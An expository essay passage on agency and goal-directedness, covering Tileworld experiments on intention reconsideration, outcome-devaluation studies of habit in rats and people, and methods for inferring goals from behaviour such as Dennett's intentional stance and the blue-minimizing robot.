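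| A spare tube of another kind, which is worse | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube that is slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | No |
| A spare tube that is slightly better but slow to compare | Carries on | Yes, other jobs are waiting |

No override could get all six cases right. To trigger reconsideration only when it would lead to a worthwhile change, the override would have to predict the result of the deliberation, which would make the deliberation unnecessary. A designer can only aim for an override that works well on average. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, but if tubes hardly differ, it should ignore the spare.

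### Kinny and Georgeff's experiment

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, described a simulation for testing such strategies. A robot moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and earns points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear as it works. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the task by removing the tiles, so the robot scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. The robot always knew where every hole was, without spending any time finding out, and planned a route to one hole at a time.

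Kinny and Georgeff measured *effectiveness*, the robot's score divided by the maximum possible score, and averaged five games for each point on their graphs. They varied how fast the world changed and how long the robot took to plan. A cautious robot replanned after every step, an intermediate one after every four steps, and a bold one only when it reached the end of its plan.

Suppose a hole is eight steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold robot plans once and arrives after 2 + 8 = 10 units. The middling robot plans twice and takes 12, while the cautious one plans eight times and takes 24. If the hole vanishes after 15 units, only the cautious robot misses it, even though all its plans were correct.

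In the experiment, the bold robot did best when planning took a long time or the world changed slowly. The cautious robot did better when planning took little time and the world changed quickly, because the bold one kept heading for holes that had vanished.

Kinny and Georgeff then changed the bold robot so that it also replanned whenever its target vanished. This version, which resembles Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent, beat the more cautious robots throughout. By checking only whether its target still existed, the robot got most of the benefit of caution without having to reconsider targets that were still there.

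### When to think again

Kinny and Georgeff's original three robots reconsidered after a fixed number of steps or at the end of a plan, whatever had happened. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani finds this too crude, because the decision to reconsider should depend on how the agent or its surroundings have changed.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated and extended the experiment, using the kind of filtering she had proposed with Bratman and Israel. She also gave the robot more to think about. It had to keep itself supplied with fuel, and it earned extra points for matching a tile's shape to the hole. It could carry several tiles at once, but this used more fuel. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination, for a total of 7,854 trials.

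The most committed robot did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. As the world sped up, its advantage grew and then shrank. In a slow world, few new options appear and the robot has time to consider them. In a faster one, time spent thinking does more harm, so the robot does better to think less. But in a very fast world it completes only a small share of the available tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores matters more.

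A designer who doesn't know how fast the world will change can't choose the right degree of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, therefore built a robot that decides during the game whether to reconsider. It keeps going as long as

distance to target < average distance to a square ÷ estimated number of new holes

where the new holes are those that have appeared since it last deliberated. If the average distance is 10 and the robot estimates that there are two new holes, it keeps going when its target is three steps away and reconsiders when the target is eight steps away.

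When planning took no time, this adaptive robot did better than both the bold and the cautious robot at every rate of change. The bold robot beat the cautious one until the world took about 28 steps for each step the robot took, and lost to it in faster worlds. The bold robot's wins are odd, since the cautious one lost no time by replanning. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that one should stick to a plan when little is changing, but this doesn't explain why checking made the cautious robot do worse.

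When each plan took four time steps, the cautious robot did worst, and the adaptive robot scored about as well as the bold one but moved much less.

A defender of calculation could treat thinking as another action that takes time, and have the agent calculate whether it is worthwhile. The adaptive robot is based on this theory, but the calculation also takes time. Schut and Wooldridge keep it short by using a very rough estimate that ignores how many points the holes are worth and where the new ones are. Cariani doubts that comparing two such estimates counts as reasoning about reasoning.

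Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is much better in at least one respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. In Tileworld, this could be a hole's points or its distance, each with its own threshold. An option that was slightly better in every respect would not trigger reconsideration, even if the agent would have chosen it after full deliberation. That seems an acceptable drawback in a quick test, but Cariani leaves it to future simulations to compare the proposal with its rivals.

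### A table with every answer

These experiments compare strategies with one another, but don't show how far each falls short of the best possible strategy. To find that strategy, one can describe Tileworld as a *Markov decision process*, which specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and the reward for each action. The solution is a *policy*, which lists the best action for every state. A policy is a literal version of the mapping from beliefs and desires to actions. The rewards correspond to desires, and the agent looks up the action for the state it believes it is in.

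The difficulty is the length of the list. On an n × n grid, the robot can be on any of n² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are n² × 2^(n²) states. Simari and Parsons worked out the consequences for small grids in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*.

| Grid | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4,608 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 × 5 | 838,860,800 |
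| 7 × 7 | about 10¹⁶ |
| 10 × 10 | about 10³² |

They judged that computing the best policy directly was feasible only for grids up to 4 × 4 or 5 × 5. For larger grids they used approximations, such as a policy based on only the three nearest holes, or one that combines four overlapping 4 × 4 grids into a window around the robot. On a 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation beat a BDI robot even when planning took the BDI robot no time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI robot never did worse than the two approximations they tested, and it did far better when the world changed slowly. The robot using the window could see only three squares in each direction, while the BDI robot could consider every hole.

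Simari and Parsons called their approximations crude. Programs have since learned to play Go better than any human, and Go has more possible positions than a 20 × 20 Tileworld has states. So a BDI robot might no longer win on the larger grid, but the result still shows that the best method in theory can lose once an agent has to approximate it.

The later paper *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) proves that a BDI agent would follow the best policy if it always chose the best intention and the best plan for it. But a BDI agent normally chooses an intention before working out how to achieve it. To choose the best intention, it would already need to know how much effort each one would take and how likely each was to succeed, and finding this out is much of the work that committing to an intention was supposed to save.

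### What the robot gets for free

Kinny and Georgeff's robot is never wrong about where the holes are, so the experiment can't show how commitment works out for an agent with false beliefs, such as the hospital robot that could take an empty tray as proof of delivery. Knowing where the holes are without having to check also helps the bold robot that replans when its target vanishes. If it had to go to a hole to find out whether the hole was still there, it would often replan too late to save any time. In an earlier study, Schut and Wooldridge varied how much of the grid the robot could see and how predictable the results of its actions were, so researchers can relax these assumptions and still use Tileworld.

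Other simplifications are harder to remove. The robot doesn't have to work out which facts matter, as the woman had to when she heard about the drivers' strike. It also wants the same thing throughout the game, so it can't be tempted as Ann was by her second beer. And no other robot relies on it to reach a particular hole, although Bratman argued that people have reason to form intentions partly because intentions help them coordinate.

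### Why people stick to their goals

In experiments, people often persist with a goal for longer than would maximize their score. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, reviews this research. (This is Eleanor Holton, not the philosopher Richard Holton.) The usual explanation is that people hate to waste what they have already invested. But in one study, adults and children chose between two goals and learned only afterwards what each would require. They tended to stick with their first choice, even though they had not yet invested anything in it.

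Holton and colleagues offer three other explanations, one of which is that choosing a goal saves thought, as it does for the Tileworld robot. Someone who has decided to make lasagne can ignore the ingredients for every other recipe. In one experiment, people worked towards a goal while the value of that goal and of the alternatives changed. As they progressed, they paid less and less attention to the alternatives but still noticed when their own goal lost value. Much like them, the bold robot ignores new holes but replans when its target vanishes. But the robot always had information about the other holes, whereas the more committed people were worse at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives.

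People can also be flexible about the means to a goal but rigid about the goal itself. If the usual shop has run out of lasagne sheets, a cook may drive across town for some when he could have made a curry. Rao and Georgeff favoured the opposite mix of strategies, with flexible ends and fixed means.

The second explanation is that commitment protects a goal from temptation. The cook who passes a takeaway on his way home may not notice it, or may want it less than he would have without a plan for dinner. Ann's resolution was also meant to solve the problem of temptation.

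The third explanation is that a goal can supply motivation of its own. A child may work hard on a tower of blocks and knock it down as soon as it is finished. Holton and colleagues borrow an adult example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who observed that people take up a game for one reason and play it for another. Someone may join a football match for the exercise and the company, but once it starts he mainly wants to win.

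These explanations show how persistence could be useful in everyday life, where thinking takes effort and temptation is common. They don't show that people persist to the right degree, and in many of the experiments in the review, people persisted too long for the task. The third explanation also has no counterpart in Tileworld, where choosing a hole doesn't raise its score. A footballer who plays on with a bad injury may be trying to win a match he joined for his health.

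## The rat and the devalued food: goal-directed action and habit

The footballer who plays on with a bad injury still wants to win, but people and animals can also keep doing something when they no longer want anything it brings. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of switching on a light. Someone may do it because she wants to read, or just because she has walked into a dark room. In the second case, she may still reach for the switch after it has broken. As long as the light works, an onlooker can't tell the two cases apart.

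Psychologists have a test for distinguishing goal-directed behaviour from habit in animals. They call behaviour *goal-directed* when it depends on a representation of the outcome and of how the action leads to it. A *habit* is behaviour that a situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is currently worth to the animal.

### Spoiling the food

The Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleague Christopher Adams first obtained a clear result with this test, called *outcome devaluation*, in 1981. It has three stages:

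1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. With no lever to press, the rat eats some pellets and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few repetitions it eats far fewer of them. Rats in a control group also get pellets and injections, but far enough apart that they go on liking the pellets.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenters count its presses.

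The rat has never fallen ill after pressing the lever. To press less in the third stage, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now nasty. The lever delivers no pellets in this stage, because otherwise the rat could taste one and learn from that to stop. Adams and Dickinson's rats had each earned 100 pellets, and those with the aversion pressed less than the others.

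Satiety, like illness, can devalue a food. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters gave mice 45 minutes to drink their fill of a flavoured liquid before the test. After limited training, the mice pressed less if they had just drunk the flavour they had previously earned by pressing than if they had just drunk a different one.

Dickinson calls an action goal-directed only if it depends on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome and on the outcome's current value to the animal. These conditions are close to the belief and the desire in the belief-desire model. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) hold that nobody should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires without experimental evidence of both.

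Devaluation changes the desire, but experimenters can also test the belief by changing what the action does. In a 1998 experiment by Dickinson and others, which Nelson describes, rats earned pellets by pressing two levers. The experimenters then added free sugar water, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. A rat could get both foods by using the other lever. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever during training learned to avoid the lever that delayed the sugar water, while rats that had earned 360 kept pressing it.

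Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that fails the same kind of test. It had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. Once the pecking died out, food followed the signal again, and this started the pigeon pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. The pigeon got food only when it did not peck, which counts against Allen and Bekoff's suggestion that an animal might go on believing that its behaviour works if it still gets food often enough.

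### A hundred pellets or five hundred

In 1982 Adams tested the old idea that practice turns actions into habits. He mainly compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500, at one pellet per press. He then varied the number of presses, the number of pellets and the spacing of the sessions. This table draws on Nelson's account, and every rat in its last five rows first earned 50 pellets for 50 presses.

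| Further training | Total presses | Pellets earned | Did devaluation reduce pressing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pellet for every press | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| A pellet for every press | 500 | 500 | No |
| One pellet per nine presses, over two days in all | about 500 | 100 | Yes |
| One pellet per nine presses, over ten days in all | about 500 | 100 | No |
| One pellet per ten presses, one session | about 550 | 100 | Yes |
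| One pellet per ten presses, nine sessions | about 4,550 | 500 | No |
| Nine sessions of free pellets without a lever, then one pellet per ten presses | about 550 | 100 | No |

The rats with 500 pellets had also acquired the aversion. When the lever began to deliver pellets again, those that had been ill pressed less than the controls, just as in the 100-pellet group. Until then, the aversion had no effect on their pressing.

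The rest of the table fits less well with the idea that practice produces habits. Five hundred presses in two days did not produce a habit, and the rats in the last row developed one after earning only 100 pellets, apparently because they had eaten so many others for free.

How the rats earn the food also matters. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared two kinds of schedule in 1983. On a ratio schedule, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as many pellets. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster gains little. After the same modest amount of training, the rats on ratio schedules pressed less once the food was devalued, but those on interval schedules did not. Dickinson's explanation is that an animal stays goal-directed as long as it experiences a correlation between how much it responds and how much it gets. Nelson's experiments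 support a similar view, since overtrained rats became sensitive to the food's value again when he changed the schedule or the size of the reward.

Some rats do not form the habit even after long training. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found in 1985 that extensively trained rats were still sensitive to devaluation, but they had trained each rat on several responses and two rewards. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats could work for alcohol or sugar water. After at least 100 sessions, they still pressed the alcohol lever less if they had just had alcohol, although individual rats varied.

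### Searching and looking up

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explain these results by supposing that the brain has two ways of working out what an action is worth. The *model-based* system searches through a model of what each action leads to and adds up what the results are worth now. The *model-free* system looks up a single stored number for each action, based on how much reward the action has brought in the past.

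Suppose a rat can press a lever for pellets or pull a chain for sugar water, and each action works nine times out of ten. A pellet is worth 1 to the rat and a drink of sugar water 0.6. Illness then lowers a pellet's value to −1.

| | Lever | Chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, before illness | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | lever |
| Search, after illness | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | chain |
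| Stored value, before illness | 0.9 | 0.54 | lever |
| Stored value, after illness | 0.9 | 0.54 | lever |

The stored 0.9 does not record that the lever produced *pellets*, so nothing that happens to pellets elsewhere can change it. It changes only when the rat presses the lever and something follows. A simple rule for this is

new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value)

If the rat presses and gets a nasty pellet, the lever's value falls to 0.9 + 0.2 × (−1 − 0.9) = 0.52. This is less than the chain's 0.54, so a single pellet would be enough to hide the difference between the two methods. A press that produces nothing also lowers the stored value, to 0.72, but it does so equally for a rat that still likes pellets, which is why the experimenters need a control group.

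Searching looks better in this example, but it takes time and memory, and Daw and colleagues assume that each further step of the search adds some error. Looking up a stored value adds almost none, but stored values are slow to learn. A rat in the usual experiment has to press the lever and then go to a food tray. The first pellet raises the stored value of going to the tray, and some of this value passes back to the lever only on later occasions. With a model, the rat can use the first pellet to revise both values at once.

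Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever method is less uncertain for a given action. In their simulations, search is more certain early in training. With more training, looking up the value becomes more certain for the lever, which is two steps from the food, but not for the tray, which is one step away. This matches a less well-supported finding that overtrained rats still press the lever after devaluation but stop going to the tray. If a rat has two actions and two foods, its experience is spread over more possibilities, so the stored values stay unreliable and the brain keeps using search. A real rat in the example above would therefore probably switch to the chain, as Colwill and Rescorla's results suggest.

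On this account a habit is not irrational, because it is a way to pursue the same rewards as goal-directed action with less computation. The Tileworld robot also saved computation when it stuck to its plan.

Studies of brain damage support the claim that there are two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remain sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front, ignore the food's new value even after brief training. In 2003 Coutureau and Killcross temporarily shut down a neighbouring area, the infralimbic cortex, in overtrained rats, and the rats became goal-directed again. Like Aristotle's drunk, the overtrained rats had evidently kept their knowledge of what the lever was for but had not been using it.

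### People who keep pressing

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to do the same with people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have succeeded in 2009. Their participants, lying in a brain scanner, pressed keys in response to abstract pictures to earn two snacks, which they would receive at the end. Some trained for one day and others for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer appealing. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

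De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to produce habits in the laboratory, two of them with a task very similar to Tricomi's. Pool and colleagues, in a study at several sites, also found no effect of longer training, as did Gera and colleagues, who scanned their participants as Tricomi had. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes three experiments that used the other criterion. Pressing a key first raised the chance of a reward and later lowered it, and people who had trained for three days reduced their pressing as much as people with less training.

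Pool's and Gera's groups noticed, however, that most of their participants had not adjusted to the devaluation at all, even after one day. They concluded that the task produced habits so readily that one day was enough.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues give a simpler explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation* (July 2026), which is that the participants still wanted the snack. They knew nobody would make them eat it immediately, so they might have been earning it for later, trying to do well in the experiment, or pressing because they were bored. Some may have stopped eating before they were really full. The snack's average rating did fall, but an average can fall because a few people have gone off the food completely.

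So Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money as the reward. They trained 107 students for one day or three, then turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Longer training again made no difference, but this time most of the students stopped responding for the devalued reward. The researchers had predicted that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed group, but a minority carried on responding. Those students were more likely than the rest to have misunderstood the instructions about which reward had changed. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed Pool's and Gera's data and found that people were more likely to carry on responding for a snack if eating it had done little to put them off it.

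This is good evidence against habits that form in a day, but weaker evidence about habits in general, because three days of key presses is very little compared with years of leaving by the same door. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* did find an effect of practice when people had to respond quickly. Participants had to switch between two sets of learned responses, and those with extra practice on one set were biased towards it when they responded within about half a second to a second. The bias largely disappeared when they had two or three seconds. No reward lost its value in that comparison, so it shows a bias towards practised responses and not indifference to an outcome. Still, it suggests that habits could account for some of the gap between what people intend and what they do, mainly when they are in a hurry.

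### When the rat presses anyway

The snack experiments show that a failed devaluation test can easily mislead, because a rat or a person who keeps responding may be acting from habit or may still want the outcome. A rat may also need to taste the food again before it "knows" that it no longer likes it.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half fell ill straight after their only session with sugar water and half six hours later, which was too late to affect their liking for it. During that session the two groups had worked at nearly the same rates:

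| | First action, per minute | Second action, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Ill immediately | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Ill six hours later | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats that had been ill immediately performed the second action less often than the other rats, but performed the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again after their illness also performed the first action less often.

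These rats had too little training with sugar water for a habit to be the obvious explanation. Balleine and colleagues think the first action depends on how good the rat has found the sugar water to be. Until the rat tastes it again, it acts on an old value. In belief-desire terms, its desire is out of date. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting the food makes the model-based system's estimates more certain, so that this system takes over from the stored values. If they are right, rats whose stored-value system is damaged should not need the extra taste. Rescorla found that in some cases rats cut back without it.

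The second action poses the opposite problem, because an animal could press less after devaluation without working out that pressing leads to something it dislikes. Balleine and colleagues think that cues that go with the food influence actions close to it more directly, and that these cues lose their attraction when the food is devalued.

Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment can settle whether an action rests on a belief and a desire, and that experimenters may change the wrong thing. But they don't think this justifies keeping the explanation whatever the results. People naturally say that a sunflower wants the light, and an explanation by beliefs and desires means little unless some result would count against it.

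### One press, two systems

In results Dickinson published in 1985, rats with an aversion to the food pressed the lever less but did not stop. If the pressing was a habit, devaluing the food should have had no effect, and if it was goal-directed, it is odd that the rats pressed at all. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Action* argues that habitual and goal-directed processes can influence the same action at the same time, so it is a mistake to sort actions into habits and goal-directed actions.

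There are other reasons to doubt a clean division between goal-directed action and habit. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* points out that most studies test either the value of the outcome or its connection with the action, although different brain mechanisms may underlie each. An animal could therefore meet one of Dickinson's criteria and fail the other. Daw and colleagues call their own strict separation of the two systems a simplification. A brain could search a few steps ahead and then use a stored value for everything beyond, as a chess player works through some moves and judges the resulting position by how it looks. A rat that did this might know that pressing the lever leads to the tray but rely on a value for the tray stored before its illness.

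Some neuroscientists treat habits as part of goal-directed action. On their view, practice joins separate movements, such as pressing and then going to the tray, into a sequence that the animal selects as a whole to reach a goal. Once the animal has started the sequence, it no longer evaluates each step. One piece of evidence is that overtrained rats become sensitive to the food's value again after a long enough time without rewards, perhaps because the sequence has broken up. But these neuroscientists still have to explain why a rat that dislikes the pellets starts the sequence.

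When a rat presses less, and the experimenters have ruled out direct effects of food cues, the belief-desire model has passed a real test. The rat has never pressed the lever and received pellets it disliked, so its pressing must depend on both what the lever produces and what that is worth. The rat could do this without multiplying 0.9 by −1. The thought of pressing might bring pellets to mind, and the thought of pellets might disgust the rat enough to stop it.

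The devaluation test also cannot classify a single press as goal-directed or habitual, because it compares how often groups of animals press, or how often one animal presses on different days. If devaluation cuts a rat's pressing from six times a minute to two, the rat's knowledge of the food explains the drop, but the count does not show what produced the remaining two presses.

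## The robot that shoots at blue: when behaviour is evidence of a goal

Experimenters can find out why a rat presses a lever because they know how to make the food unappealing to it. An observer of an unfamiliar machine may not know which outcome to spoil, and has to start by guessing a goal from what the machine does. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the American blogger Scott Alexander described a robot for which the guess seems easy. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps its camera around and measures the colours in the image. If it finds enough blue, it stops, fires its laser at the blue area and moves on.

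Anyone watching would say the robot wants to destroy blue objects. It might be a surgical robot that kills dyed cancer cells, or a weapon against terrorists in blue uniforms. Either way, an observer who assumed this goal could predict where the robot would fire next without knowing anything about its program.

### The hologram and the lens

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that produces a hologram of a blue object. A machine that wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector. Each time the robot enters the room, it ignores the projector and fires through the hologram. Someone then covers the robot's camera with a lens that inverts colours. The robot doesn't resist, and afterwards it fires at yellow things.

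Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". One could still credit it with a more complicated goal, such as destroying whatever its current camera registers as blue, except holograms. He compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding terms until the line passes through every point. In his view, the goal of destroying blue things belonged to the robot's builders.

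The robot's failures don't prove this by themselves. The walker who came home soaked may have had a false belief about the weather, and the robot might have false beliefs too. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai described a second robot that behaves the same way but does have a goal. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers there to be no blue cells. It would also fire at the hologram, because it wrongly expects the shot to change the hologram's colour.

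A better reason to deny that Alexander's robot has the goal is that nothing it learns affects what it does. Alexander imagines giving the robot a side module with human-level intelligence and teaching it exactly how projectors work. The robot still fires at the hologram, because the program that controls the laser takes no input from the module. By this standard, Wei Dai's robot is a borderline case. Its prediction functions as a belief, but doesn't change however many times the hologram survives.

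### True believers

In *True believers* (1981), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously". On his view, there is no further question about whether it really has them. He called this way of predicting the "intentional stance". The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly.

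Dennett thought that beliefs reflect patterns in human behaviour and are not merely in the eye of the observer. Suppose a Martian can predict human movements from physics alone, while a person on Earth hears a man promise to be home for dinner and predicts that he will turn up. The man could drive, or take a bus if his car broke down, and the Martian would have to calculate each path separately. Without the concepts of belief and desire, the Martian would find it miraculous that the person's predictions kept coming true. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's remark that such patterns "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor".

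Dennett's test is easy to pass, though. He allowed that one can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, which closes a switch because it "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees and "thinks" that closing the switch will warm it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett adds a unity condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Describing all of this behaviour as food-seeking shows what it has in common, which a physiological account probably would not. A thermostat has only one way of responding to one kind of input, so attributing a goal to it unites nothing. The same is true of Alexander's robot, because one short rule covers every shot.

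A more serious objection is that good predictions in familiar conditions don't show what a system will do in new ones. Until the projector arrived, "it wants to destroy blue objects" predicted every shot. Similarly, a thermostat seems to want a warm house until someone holds a candle under it and it turns off the heating. Dennett's defenders can answer that the test should include new conditions, and that neither machine would then pass. But this doesn't help someone who has to predict, before conditions change, what the system will do afterwards. They need some reason to expect the pattern to continue, and it has to come from how similar systems have behaved or from how the system works, which for Alexander's robot they could learn by reading its program.

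### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. Their observer compares two hypotheses about a system. If it is a *device*, some rule maps its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an *agent*, it is trying to achieve a goal and usually picks the best action for it. The observer starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half, and works out how likely the observed behaviour would be under each. By Bayes' rule,

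P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. An agent had the goal of reaching one particular balloon and sometimes made a wrong move. In the table, each score is minus the natural logarithm of the behaviour's probability, so a lower score means a better fit.

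| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
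| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92% probability) |

In the second row, the scores differ by 6.85, so the triangle's path was about 940 times as likely if the triangle was an agent than if it wasn't. The third row shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The blue balloon was so hard to reach that getting there at all was good evidence of a goal.

The results depend on which agents the observer considers. The agent hypothesis wins in the fifth row only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that change their goals. If an agent had to keep one goal throughout, the hypothesis would score 92.1, and the triangle would count as a device. The observer also couldn't conclude that the triangle in the fourth row wanted to avoid walls, though its path might suggest this, because avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals. Neither hypothesis explains the random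 path well, and the observer attributes it to a device only because the agent hypothesis does slightly worse.

The same calculation applies to Alexander's robot. Suppose an agent trying to get rid of blue would mistakenly shoot the hologram one time in ten, while a device that fires at blue would shoot it 99 times in a hundred. If the robot shoots the hologram on each of three visits to the room, the odds are 9.9³, or about 970 to 1, in favour of a device. These odds would not apply to Wei Dai's robot, because an agent with its fixed false belief would also shoot the hologram every time.

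Calling something an agent doesn't imply that it deliberates. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a 2016 program whose purely reactive policy network could play Go at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would have been an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

### Three robots with one behaviour

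An observer who has decided that a system is an agent still has to work out what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a *reward function*, which rates how good each action is in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. But many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour.

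Suppose Alexander's robot is always in one of two states, with blue in view or without, and can either fire or move on. It fires whenever blue is in view and otherwise moves on. At least three pairs fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Blue: fire | Blue: move on | No blue: fire | No blue: move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
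| Indifferent: follows a fixed list, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first robot likes shooting at blue and does what it likes. The second hates it but always does the worst thing it can, and the third doesn't care. The observer already knows what the robot does in every state, so watching it longer won't help distinguish the three. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

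Preferring the simplest explanation gives us little reason to reject the second robot, however contrived it seems, if we measure simplicity as Armstrong and Mindermann do, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The second robot is then hardly more complicated than the first, since two minus signs turn one into the other. The third is close to the simplest possible, because it consists of little more than the behaviour itself, which every pair has to reproduce.

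For human beings, preferring the simplest account may even lead to the wrong answer. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of a person's desires would have to include the size of every such bias, so it would probably be far longer than an account in which she is indifferent to everything. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the rest assumes a reasonable choice of programming language, but both seem plausible.

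Looking inside the robot could rule out some of the pairs, because a program that compares rewards is different from one that follows a fixed list. The first two rows may not describe different machines, since choosing the lowest of the negative numbers is the same calculation with the signs reversed. But the difference would matter to anyone who wanted to help the robot, because they would bring it blue objects in the first case and hide them from it in the second.

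People infer one another's desires all the time, and often agree. Someone who sees Ann order a second beer might conclude that she wanted the beer, or that she wanted an evening with her book and gave too much weight to what was in front of her. Armstrong and Mindermann think people choose between such readings using shared "normative assumptions" about what is reasonable to want and how people tend to go wrong. They also think nobody could learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. Dennett built such an assumption into his strategy, in which the observer attributes the desires that a system *ought* to have.

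### Measuring how much a goal explains

The result of Dennett's test can also be a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness as how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. To predict an imperfect mouse, they consider every level of success a mouse could have and take the most random behaviour that achieves each one. This makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(β × utility), where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. The best fit is β = ln 2. Going towards the cheese then has a weight of 2 and going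 away a weight of ½, so the predicted probability of going towards it is 2/2.5, or 80%.

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the mouse did, minus the same figure for a random guess:

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal that its choices can't affect.

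MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. The agent's score fell as they made it act more randomly. The score for an agent that acted perfectly also fell when they enlarged the target area, because many more ways of moving would then have succeeded, so success was weaker evidence of a goal. This seems right, since hitting a wall with a dart doesn't show much about what the thrower was aiming at.

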